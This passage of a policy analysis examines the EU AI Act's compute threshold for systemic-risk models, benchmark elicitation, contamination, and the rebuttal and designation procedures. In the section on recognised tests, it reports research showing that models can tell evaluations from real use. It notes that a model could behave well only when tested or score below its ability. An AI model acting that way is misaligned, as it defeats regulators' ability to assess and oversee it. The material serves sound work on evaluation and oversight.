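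The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Even at the chips' peak speed, that is only about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute Alibaba used to pre-train the model. Post-training can therefore double a score without noticeably changing the compute total.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a larger effect. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek-V3's pre-trained version on the same competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Counting the model's most common answer across 64 attempts at each question raised the score to 86.7%. A provider could truthfully report any of these three figures, depending on which version it tested and how.

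These experiments probably exaggerate how much scores vary in general. The competition has only 30 problems, so the improvement from 50% to 56.7% in the s1 experiment amounts to two more correct answers. Mathematics also suits these methods well, because a computer can check the answers during training. Thinking longer does little to help a person answer a question that only requires knowing a fact, and the same is probably true of models.

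Settings can also affect scores on broader tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that most of the best results on MMLU-Pro came from elaborate methods, such as showing the model 32 examples first and choosing the best of eight answers. On agent benchmarks, a model that cannot run code or edit files may fail tasks it could otherwise complete. Too low a token limit can ruin a result altogether, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 in the JRC study.

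Safeguards can also lower a score. If a model refuses to answer questions about viruses, the scoring program may count each refusal as a wrong answer, even if the model could have answered correctly. To assess a rebuttal, the Commission would therefore need results from a version without safeguards, or at least a count of the refusals.

### Memorised questions and recognised tests

Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in a model's training data, usually raises scores. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) looked for signs of this in SWE-bench Verified, one of the six benchmarks in the JRC proposal. The researchers gave models a description of a software problem but none of the code, and asked which file contained the fault. The highest accuracy was 76% on problems from the benchmark and 53% on problems from software projects outside it.

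Part of the difference may arise simply because the benchmark uses popular projects that people discuss a lot online. Still, a model that can name the faulty file without seeing the code has an advantage that would disappear on unfamiliar software.

Contamination can help a provider that wants a low score if it raises the scores of competing models, because the provider's argument depends on the gap between its model and the best ones. Suppose two models would both score 60% on new questions, but one has seen many of the benchmark's questions in training and scores 75%. The developer of the other model could then point to a 15-point gap that does not reflect any difference in ability. Testing both models on new questions would remove the gap, but the Commission would need access to the competitor's model as well.

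A model may also recognise that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, scored 0.83, which means it would rate a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random transcript from real use 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

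The experiment measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether recognising it changed their behaviour. Recognition is most troubling in tests of behaviour, such as whether a model resists human control, because a model could behave well only when it detects a test. On a capability test, a model that recognises the test may still answer as well as it can. But a model can also be made to score below its ability, and if it can distinguish tests from real use, a low score is weaker evidence of how it will perform for customers.

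### Safeguards against misleading scores

Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss two ways a provider could get a misleadingly low score. It could make the model perform worse, either in general or on a particular benchmark, or it could test a capable model badly. They suggest several safeguards.

The regulator would prescribe exactly how to run each test, and could supply the software. For question sets, the model would reason step by step without being given examples first. Fixing the procedure would leave little room for manipulation, but a procedure that suits most models can still work badly for an unusual one.

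Agent tests are harder to standardise. Hobbhahn and colleagues would require at least a command line, a way to run Python code and a tool for editing files. They aim to compare models rather than find each one's maximum, so they do not ask for the best possible software around the model. The comparison works only if the same setup brings out a similar share of every model's ability. A model trained to use different tools could look much weaker than it is. Hobbhahn and colleagues also accept that deliberate under-elicitation is easier in these tests.

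**Hidden test sets.** The Commission could keep some questions secret and compare a model's results on them with its results on the public ones. A large difference in either direction would suggest that the developer had trained the model on the public questions to raise or lower its score. The comparison would not detect a model that underperforms equally on both sets.

If the regulator gets a substantially better result "with the same methods" that the provider says it used, the regulator's score replaces the provider's. This deals well with careless or false reporting. But if a provider openly uses a weak method, a better score from a different method would not automatically replace its own. The Commission could go further by requiring the provider to use a reasonable level of elicitation, and by treating any higher score that the Commission obtains with ordinary tools as evidence against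 the rebuttal.

Providers would not be allowed to train on benchmark questions, whether to raise or lower the score. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could reveal breaches. The AI Office now has a secure channel for whistleblowers, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Whistleblowing depends on an employee knowing that something is wrong and being willing to report it, and a small team may have no such person.

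Hobbhahn and colleagues expect providers to avoid low scores because such scores make a model look bad to customers. This deters them less in a rebuttal, since they submit the evidence confidentially. But once the model is on sale, the Commission can compare the scores in the rebuttal with those in the provider's advertising. If the same model gets 52% in the rebuttal and 80% in the advertising, the provider has to explain the difference.

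The Commission would learn more from the raw results than from a score. It could ask for every answer the model gave, the exact settings, and a list of all the test runs, including those the provider left out. The answers would show whether the model refused, ran out of tokens or lost points because the scoring program did not recognise a correct answer. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that providers currently have no general duty to explain choices such as when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public list of choices that providers would have to disclose but could still make freely. The Commission could ask for the same disclosure when a provider tries to rebut the presumption, and reject arguments that do not include it.

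### Showing that a capability is absent

Showing that a model can do something is easier than showing that it cannot. If a model finds a serious flaw in software it has never seen, and an expert confirms the flaw, that is good evidence of the capability, even if it happens only once. A failure might only mean that the tester used a poor prompt, stopped too early or left out a useful tool.

Even with fixed settings, ruling out occasional success takes many failed attempts. A model with a 5.8% success rate on a task still has about a 5% chance of failing 50 times in a row, so 50 straight failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above 5.8%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 straight failures. A model with a 1% success rate can still be useful to an attacker who can recognise a correct result, since 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

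This calculation accounts only for luck. It cannot show how the model would perform with a better prompt or another round of post-training, and neither can any number of repeated failures with the same method.

A provider making the capability argument has to prove only that its model is clearly behind the most advanced ones, not that it lacks an ability altogether. The gap therefore has to be larger than any gain that better elicitation could plausibly produce. The higher forecast for Alder, the imaginary model just above the compute threshold, was 24 points below the best models, but the open model in the s1 experiment gained 30 points from brief training and longer reasoning. Alder's provider would need to show that it had already used such methods, or that they added little on its chosen benchmarks.

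The risk argument is much harder to prove because the provider would have to rule out dangerous abilities across many fields. If it compared its model with older ones, it would have to test those just as thoroughly, because failing a weak test wouldn't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

In a rebuttal, the provider has the harder job of showing that its model lacks capability or risk. But it also has the model, the training records and the staff who know how to get the best results from the model, so it is reasonable to give the provider the burden of proof.

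When the Commission designates a model for equivalence, the burden reverses, and the Commission has to show that the capabilities are present, often with no more access than a customer has. That access may be enough if the model scores well on new questions, because a high score shows that the model is at least that capable. The Commission learns much less from a low score, since its test may have failed to bring out what the model can do.

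## Who can change the threshold, and whether compute should remain the trigger

The compute threshold largely determines how many models go through rebuttal and how many through designation, and the Commission can change it without new legislation.

### What a delegated act can change

Under Article 51(3), the European Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds and supplement benchmarks and indicators when necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. This is a duty, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary, so a government or company that wants a different threshold would struggle to force a change in court.

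Either the European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act during the objection period, but neither can rewrite it.

The Commission could use a delegated act to raise or lower the 10^25 FLOP threshold or to add a capability test. It probably could not abolish the compute presumption or move the duties from models to companies, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislators.

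Raising the threshold would also affect models already on the market. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be subject to the presumption. The compute limit would also rise for companies that modify another developer's model with systemic risk without knowing how much compute went into the original. Their limit is a third of the threshold, so it would go from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

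### The requests for a higher threshold

In January 2025, France asked the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators before providers' duties began that August, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). Bertuzzi reported that by July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism, which Article 52(2) already provides.

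The most specific request is in a three-page paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, which asks the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before August 2025. The paper names no author, but according to the German parliament's lobby register, Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economy ministry on 23 June 2025 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

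Microsoft argued that the 10^25 FLOP threshold was too blunt and covered models less capable than those legislators had meant to include. It accepted compute as the most practical measure for now, but wanted providers to be able to use a capability test instead.

The Commission planned to brief member states at a meeting of the AI Board, which was moved from September to 24 October 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back*). The European Commission's website lists five later meetings, the latest on 18 November 2026. The threshold is still 10^25.

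### How many models cross the threshold

When Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, Inflection-2, from the American company Inflection, was the only model available in the EU that its developer had officially reported as above 10^25 FLOP. Outside estimates put a few others above the threshold, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

A year later, the research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP worldwide and could not rule out another 22. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch estimated some of the figures from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the method put Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the true figure, which is below the threshold.

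Epoch gave a numerical estimate for 25 of the 33 models. These estimates show roughly what a higher threshold would have done in mid-2025:

| Threshold | Models at or above it, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 25 |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 16 |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 |

Under Microsoft's proposal, the presumption would have covered only xAI's Grok-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and any models above the threshold among the eight without a compute estimate. It would no longer have covered GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both released earlier that year. Hobbhahn and colleagues considered Claude Sonnet 4 a realistic reference model for high-impact capabilities in July 2025, so on their view a threshold of 10^26 would have been too high at the time. Doubling the existing threshold would have been easier to defend, because it would have removed nine models, most of them from 2023 and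 2024, and kept most of the leading ones.

The case for a higher threshold has become stronger since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, counting models built from the same large training run only once:

| | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative scenario | about 10 | 61 |
| Median scenario | about 30 | 235 |
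| Aggressive scenario | about 80 | 528 |

These are forecasts from May 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 in the coming months.

Under the median forecast, raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would delay the growth in the number of models above it by only about a year and a half. About as many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 as exceeded 10^25 in mid-2025. This fits Epoch's assumption that the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months.

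### How much compute a given capability needs

Developers also improve architectures and training methods, so they need less compute to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues, cited by Heim and Koessler, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell 2.8-fold each year. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, and the rate may have changed since 2023.

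Suppose the compute needed falls threefold a year. The time it takes for a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP to need only 10^24 is:

years = log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1

With a halving time of 5 months the same fall would take about 1.4 years, and with 14 months about 3.9 years.

This rate describes the number of operations in training, not their price. Heim and Koessler cite a study that found that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. Cheaper chips let more companies afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but they don't make the resulting model any better. The price of using a finished model doesn't measure training efficiency either, because it can also fall for other reasons, such as competition or more efficient ways of generating answers.

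Article 51(3) lists "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to update the thresholds. Heim and Koessler suspect that the second phrase reflects a misunderstanding, because better hardware does not change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do. It does affect who has to comply, because it makes such a training run cheaper. They estimate that the run cost about $7 million in 2024, counting only chip rental at a low price. If the trend in chip prices continued, it would cost about $3.5 million in late 2026, which many start-ups can afford.

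### Whether the threshold should rise or fall

The threshold seems to need raising as training runs grow and lowering as training methods improve. Which matters more depends on what the threshold is supposed to capture. The table below assumes that the largest training run now uses 10^26 FLOP, that this figure grows 4.6-fold a year, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year.

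| Years from now | Largest training run | Compute needed to match today's best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 9.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

A threshold meant to find the most advanced models of the day should rise with the middle column. Better training methods make little difference to this as long as every developer has them, because the leaders benefit too. A threshold meant to find every model above a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, should fall with the right-hand column. In this example, a developer three years from now could match today's best model with well under half the compute of the present threshold.

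The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold, since it compares models with the most advanced ones. Heim and Koessler also read it this way, and conclude that the compute threshold would have to move with the frontier. But many people care about the Act because models can do harm, and a model can still do harm after a better one comes out.

Heim and Koessler treat gains in efficiency as the upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall, even for a fixed level of danger. Society may get better at defending itself, for example if models help software companies fix flaws faster than attackers can find them. Tests may also show that models of a certain size are less dangerous than regulators feared. Either would be a reason to lower the threshold more slowly, or even to raise it.

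The threshold could also move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention a rule that would set it at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. Based on Epoch's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3, the threshold in mid-2025 would have been 4.6 × 10^25, which six of the 25 models reached. With this rule, the Commission would not have to adopt a new act every year or two. However, a single company could raise the threshold for everyone with one very large training run, even if the resulting model was disappointing. Providers would also have to know how much compute the largest model used.

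Erben and colleagues, including Heim, later proposed a framework with regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. This would allow for judgement, but only the Commission can set a new threshold in response to a review.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a regulator's attention. They would then use evaluations to decide what precautions each model needs. A first filter has to be inexpensive to apply, available early, and hard to cheat, and compute does well on all three. With a given training method, a developer cannot cut compute without making the model worse, but it can lower a benchmark score without reducing the model's abilities.

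They concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each of these connections is imperfect. Suppose each had a correlation of 0.8, which is high, and the errors were independent. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. (These correlations are invented, and nobody has measured risk well enough to calculate the real ones.)

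The computer scientist Sara Hooker draws a more negative conclusion from the same weakness. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that thresholds like the EU's are likely to fail to reduce risk because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism overlooks the threshold's purpose as a first filter, which can flag some harmless models as long as a better test follows.

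Developments since 2024 have strengthened Hooker's side of the argument about prediction. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14% for any language model they knew of. They also expected improvements after pre-training to change models' relative abilities only a little. Reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of training, and it produced large gains in mathematics for DeepSeek-R1. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists reinforcement learning, distillation and greater efficiency among the developments that undermine compute thresholds.

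The argument for a filter still holds, but it fits the AI Act less well than Heim and Koessler suggested. They thought a filter should mainly trigger notification and evaluation, with any precautions easy to drop later. The Act also imposes duties on risk mitigation and cybersecurity once a model crosses the threshold. Heim and Koessler expected codes of practice to adjust these duties to each model's risk, and rebuttals to exempt models that turned out to be harmless. The Guidelines, published a year later, made rebuttals difficult. The Act therefore relies on compute more than Heim and Koessler think it should.

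### What other triggers would have to measure

Any replacement for compute needs its own measurements, and the regulator needs them early enough to act on them.

| Trigger | What someone has to measure | When the result is available |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of operations | As an estimate before training |
| Effective compute | The number of operations, and how efficient the training method is | After training |
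| Capability | Scores on agreed benchmarks, compared with a reference model | After training, with unreliable forecasts before |
| Size of the developer | Revenue, or spending on AI research | Every year, from company accounts |

**Effective compute** adjusts the FLOP count for more efficient training methods. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP using a method three times as efficient as a reference method, its effective compute is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This would catch efficient models that the present threshold misses. But measuring a method's efficiency requires comparing the model's performance with that of other models, which brings back all the problems of measuring performance. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now.

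**Capability thresholds** come closest to the legal definition. In its 2025 paper, Microsoft called capability evaluations the best metric but admitted that benchmarks did not yet provide legal certainty, because they saturate quickly and lack common standards. It proposed making the capability test optional. This would favour providers, who could keep an efficient, highly capable model out of the class by choosing the compute test, and a large but weak model out by choosing the capability test.

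The design of a capability test can matter as much as the choice to have one. A draft of the EU's code of practice let a company skip some safety work on a modified model if, among other conditions, the model scored no higher than the original on general benchmarks. Microsoft proposed requiring this only in a majority of relevant categories, and suggested six, including scientific reasoning, software engineering and autonomy. Under that rule, a modified model could be much better than the original at software engineering and autonomy and still meet this condition if it did not improve in the other four categories. Those two abilities are among the most important for cyberattacks and loss of control.

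A capability trigger also requires someone to test models that are not yet subject to special duties. The Commission could have every provider run an inexpensive first screen, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, but it would get the results only after training and so lose the early notice that was one of the legislators' reasons for choosing compute.

**Developer size** is the easiest alternative to check, because companies already keep audited accounts. It suits duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting model weights from theft or supervising how staff use unreleased models. A size threshold also exempts small firms, which a compute threshold does less reliably as chips get cheaper.

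But a company's size is a poor guide to the risk of any particular model, since a large company may release dozens of small, harmless models and a small company with an efficient method may build a dangerous one. A regulator would also have to decide whether to count the revenue of a parent company or a major investor. California's 2025 law on frontier AI avoids some of these problems by using both compute and company size. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. The EU would need to amend the AI Act to do the same, since Chapter V attaches its duties to models.

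None of these alternatives gives a regulator early warning about a particular model as easily as compute does. This is a good reason to keep compute as the trigger for notification, but a weaker reason to use it to determine a provider's duties once the model is finished and can be tested.

### Which mistake is easier to correct

No threshold will sort every model correctly. If it is too low, providers of weak models get duties they should not have, though they can contest the presumption. A threshold that is too high misses capable models, which the Commission then has to find and designate.

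| | Threshold too low | Threshold too high |
|---|---|---|
| Way to correct the mistake | Rebuttal | Designation for equivalence |
| Who has to start | The provider | The Commission, sometimes after an alert from the scientific panel |
| Who has most of the evidence | The provider | The provider |
| Who has the burden of proof | The provider | The Commission |
| Duties in the meantime | They apply | They do not apply |
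| Result if the evidence is unclear | The model stays in the class | The model stays out |

Rebuttal is easier for the Commission to handle than designation. The company seeking a rebuttal has the evidence, so the Commission only has to assess what it receives and ask for more. In a designation, the company with the evidence would rather not be noticed, so the Commission has to find the model first and may have to build a case without the right to evaluate it under Article 92.

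Rebuttals still take staff time. If each one occupies two people for six weeks, ten rebuttals a year would need about three full-time staff, and fifty would need about fourteen. Stan counted 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit, and they also have other work. A threshold that is slightly too low is manageable, but if it falls further behind every year, the unit could end up spending its time on models that nobody is worried about.

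Some providers of weak models will not file a rebuttal. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge points out that it is hard to show that unexpected abilities have not appeared in a model and will not appear later, and that the criteria leave the Commission a lot of discretion. A small company may decide that complying is cheaper than arguing, or keep its next model just under the threshold. The Commission would not see a rebuttal in either case, so a low number of filings would not prove that the threshold was right.

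Capable models that the threshold misses are even harder to spot than models it covers unnecessarily. A company with unnecessary duties can complain to its government, as several appear to have done. The provider of a capable model below the threshold has no reason to complain, and the public may learn of the mistake only after an incident. The political pressure on the Commission therefore comes mostly from those who want a higher threshold, whether or not unnecessary duties are the more serious problem.

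For these reasons, a threshold that is somewhat too low is safer than one that is too high until the Commission shows it can find and designate models below the threshold. This does not justify keeping the threshold at 10^25 indefinitely. A moderate increase would exempt the models furthest behind the frontier from the presumption and leave the Commission more time for difficult cases. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would make the Commission rely much more on designation, and it would first need a way to test models before classifying them.

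The legislators could also separate notification from the heavier duties. Providers would still notify the Commission at 10^25 FLOP, but the duties on mitigation and security would begin at a higher figure or after an evaluation. The Commission would then know about the models in between without searching for them. This would be close to the filter Heim and Koessler describe. The change would probably require amending the Act, because Articles 51 and 52 use the same condition for notification and classification.
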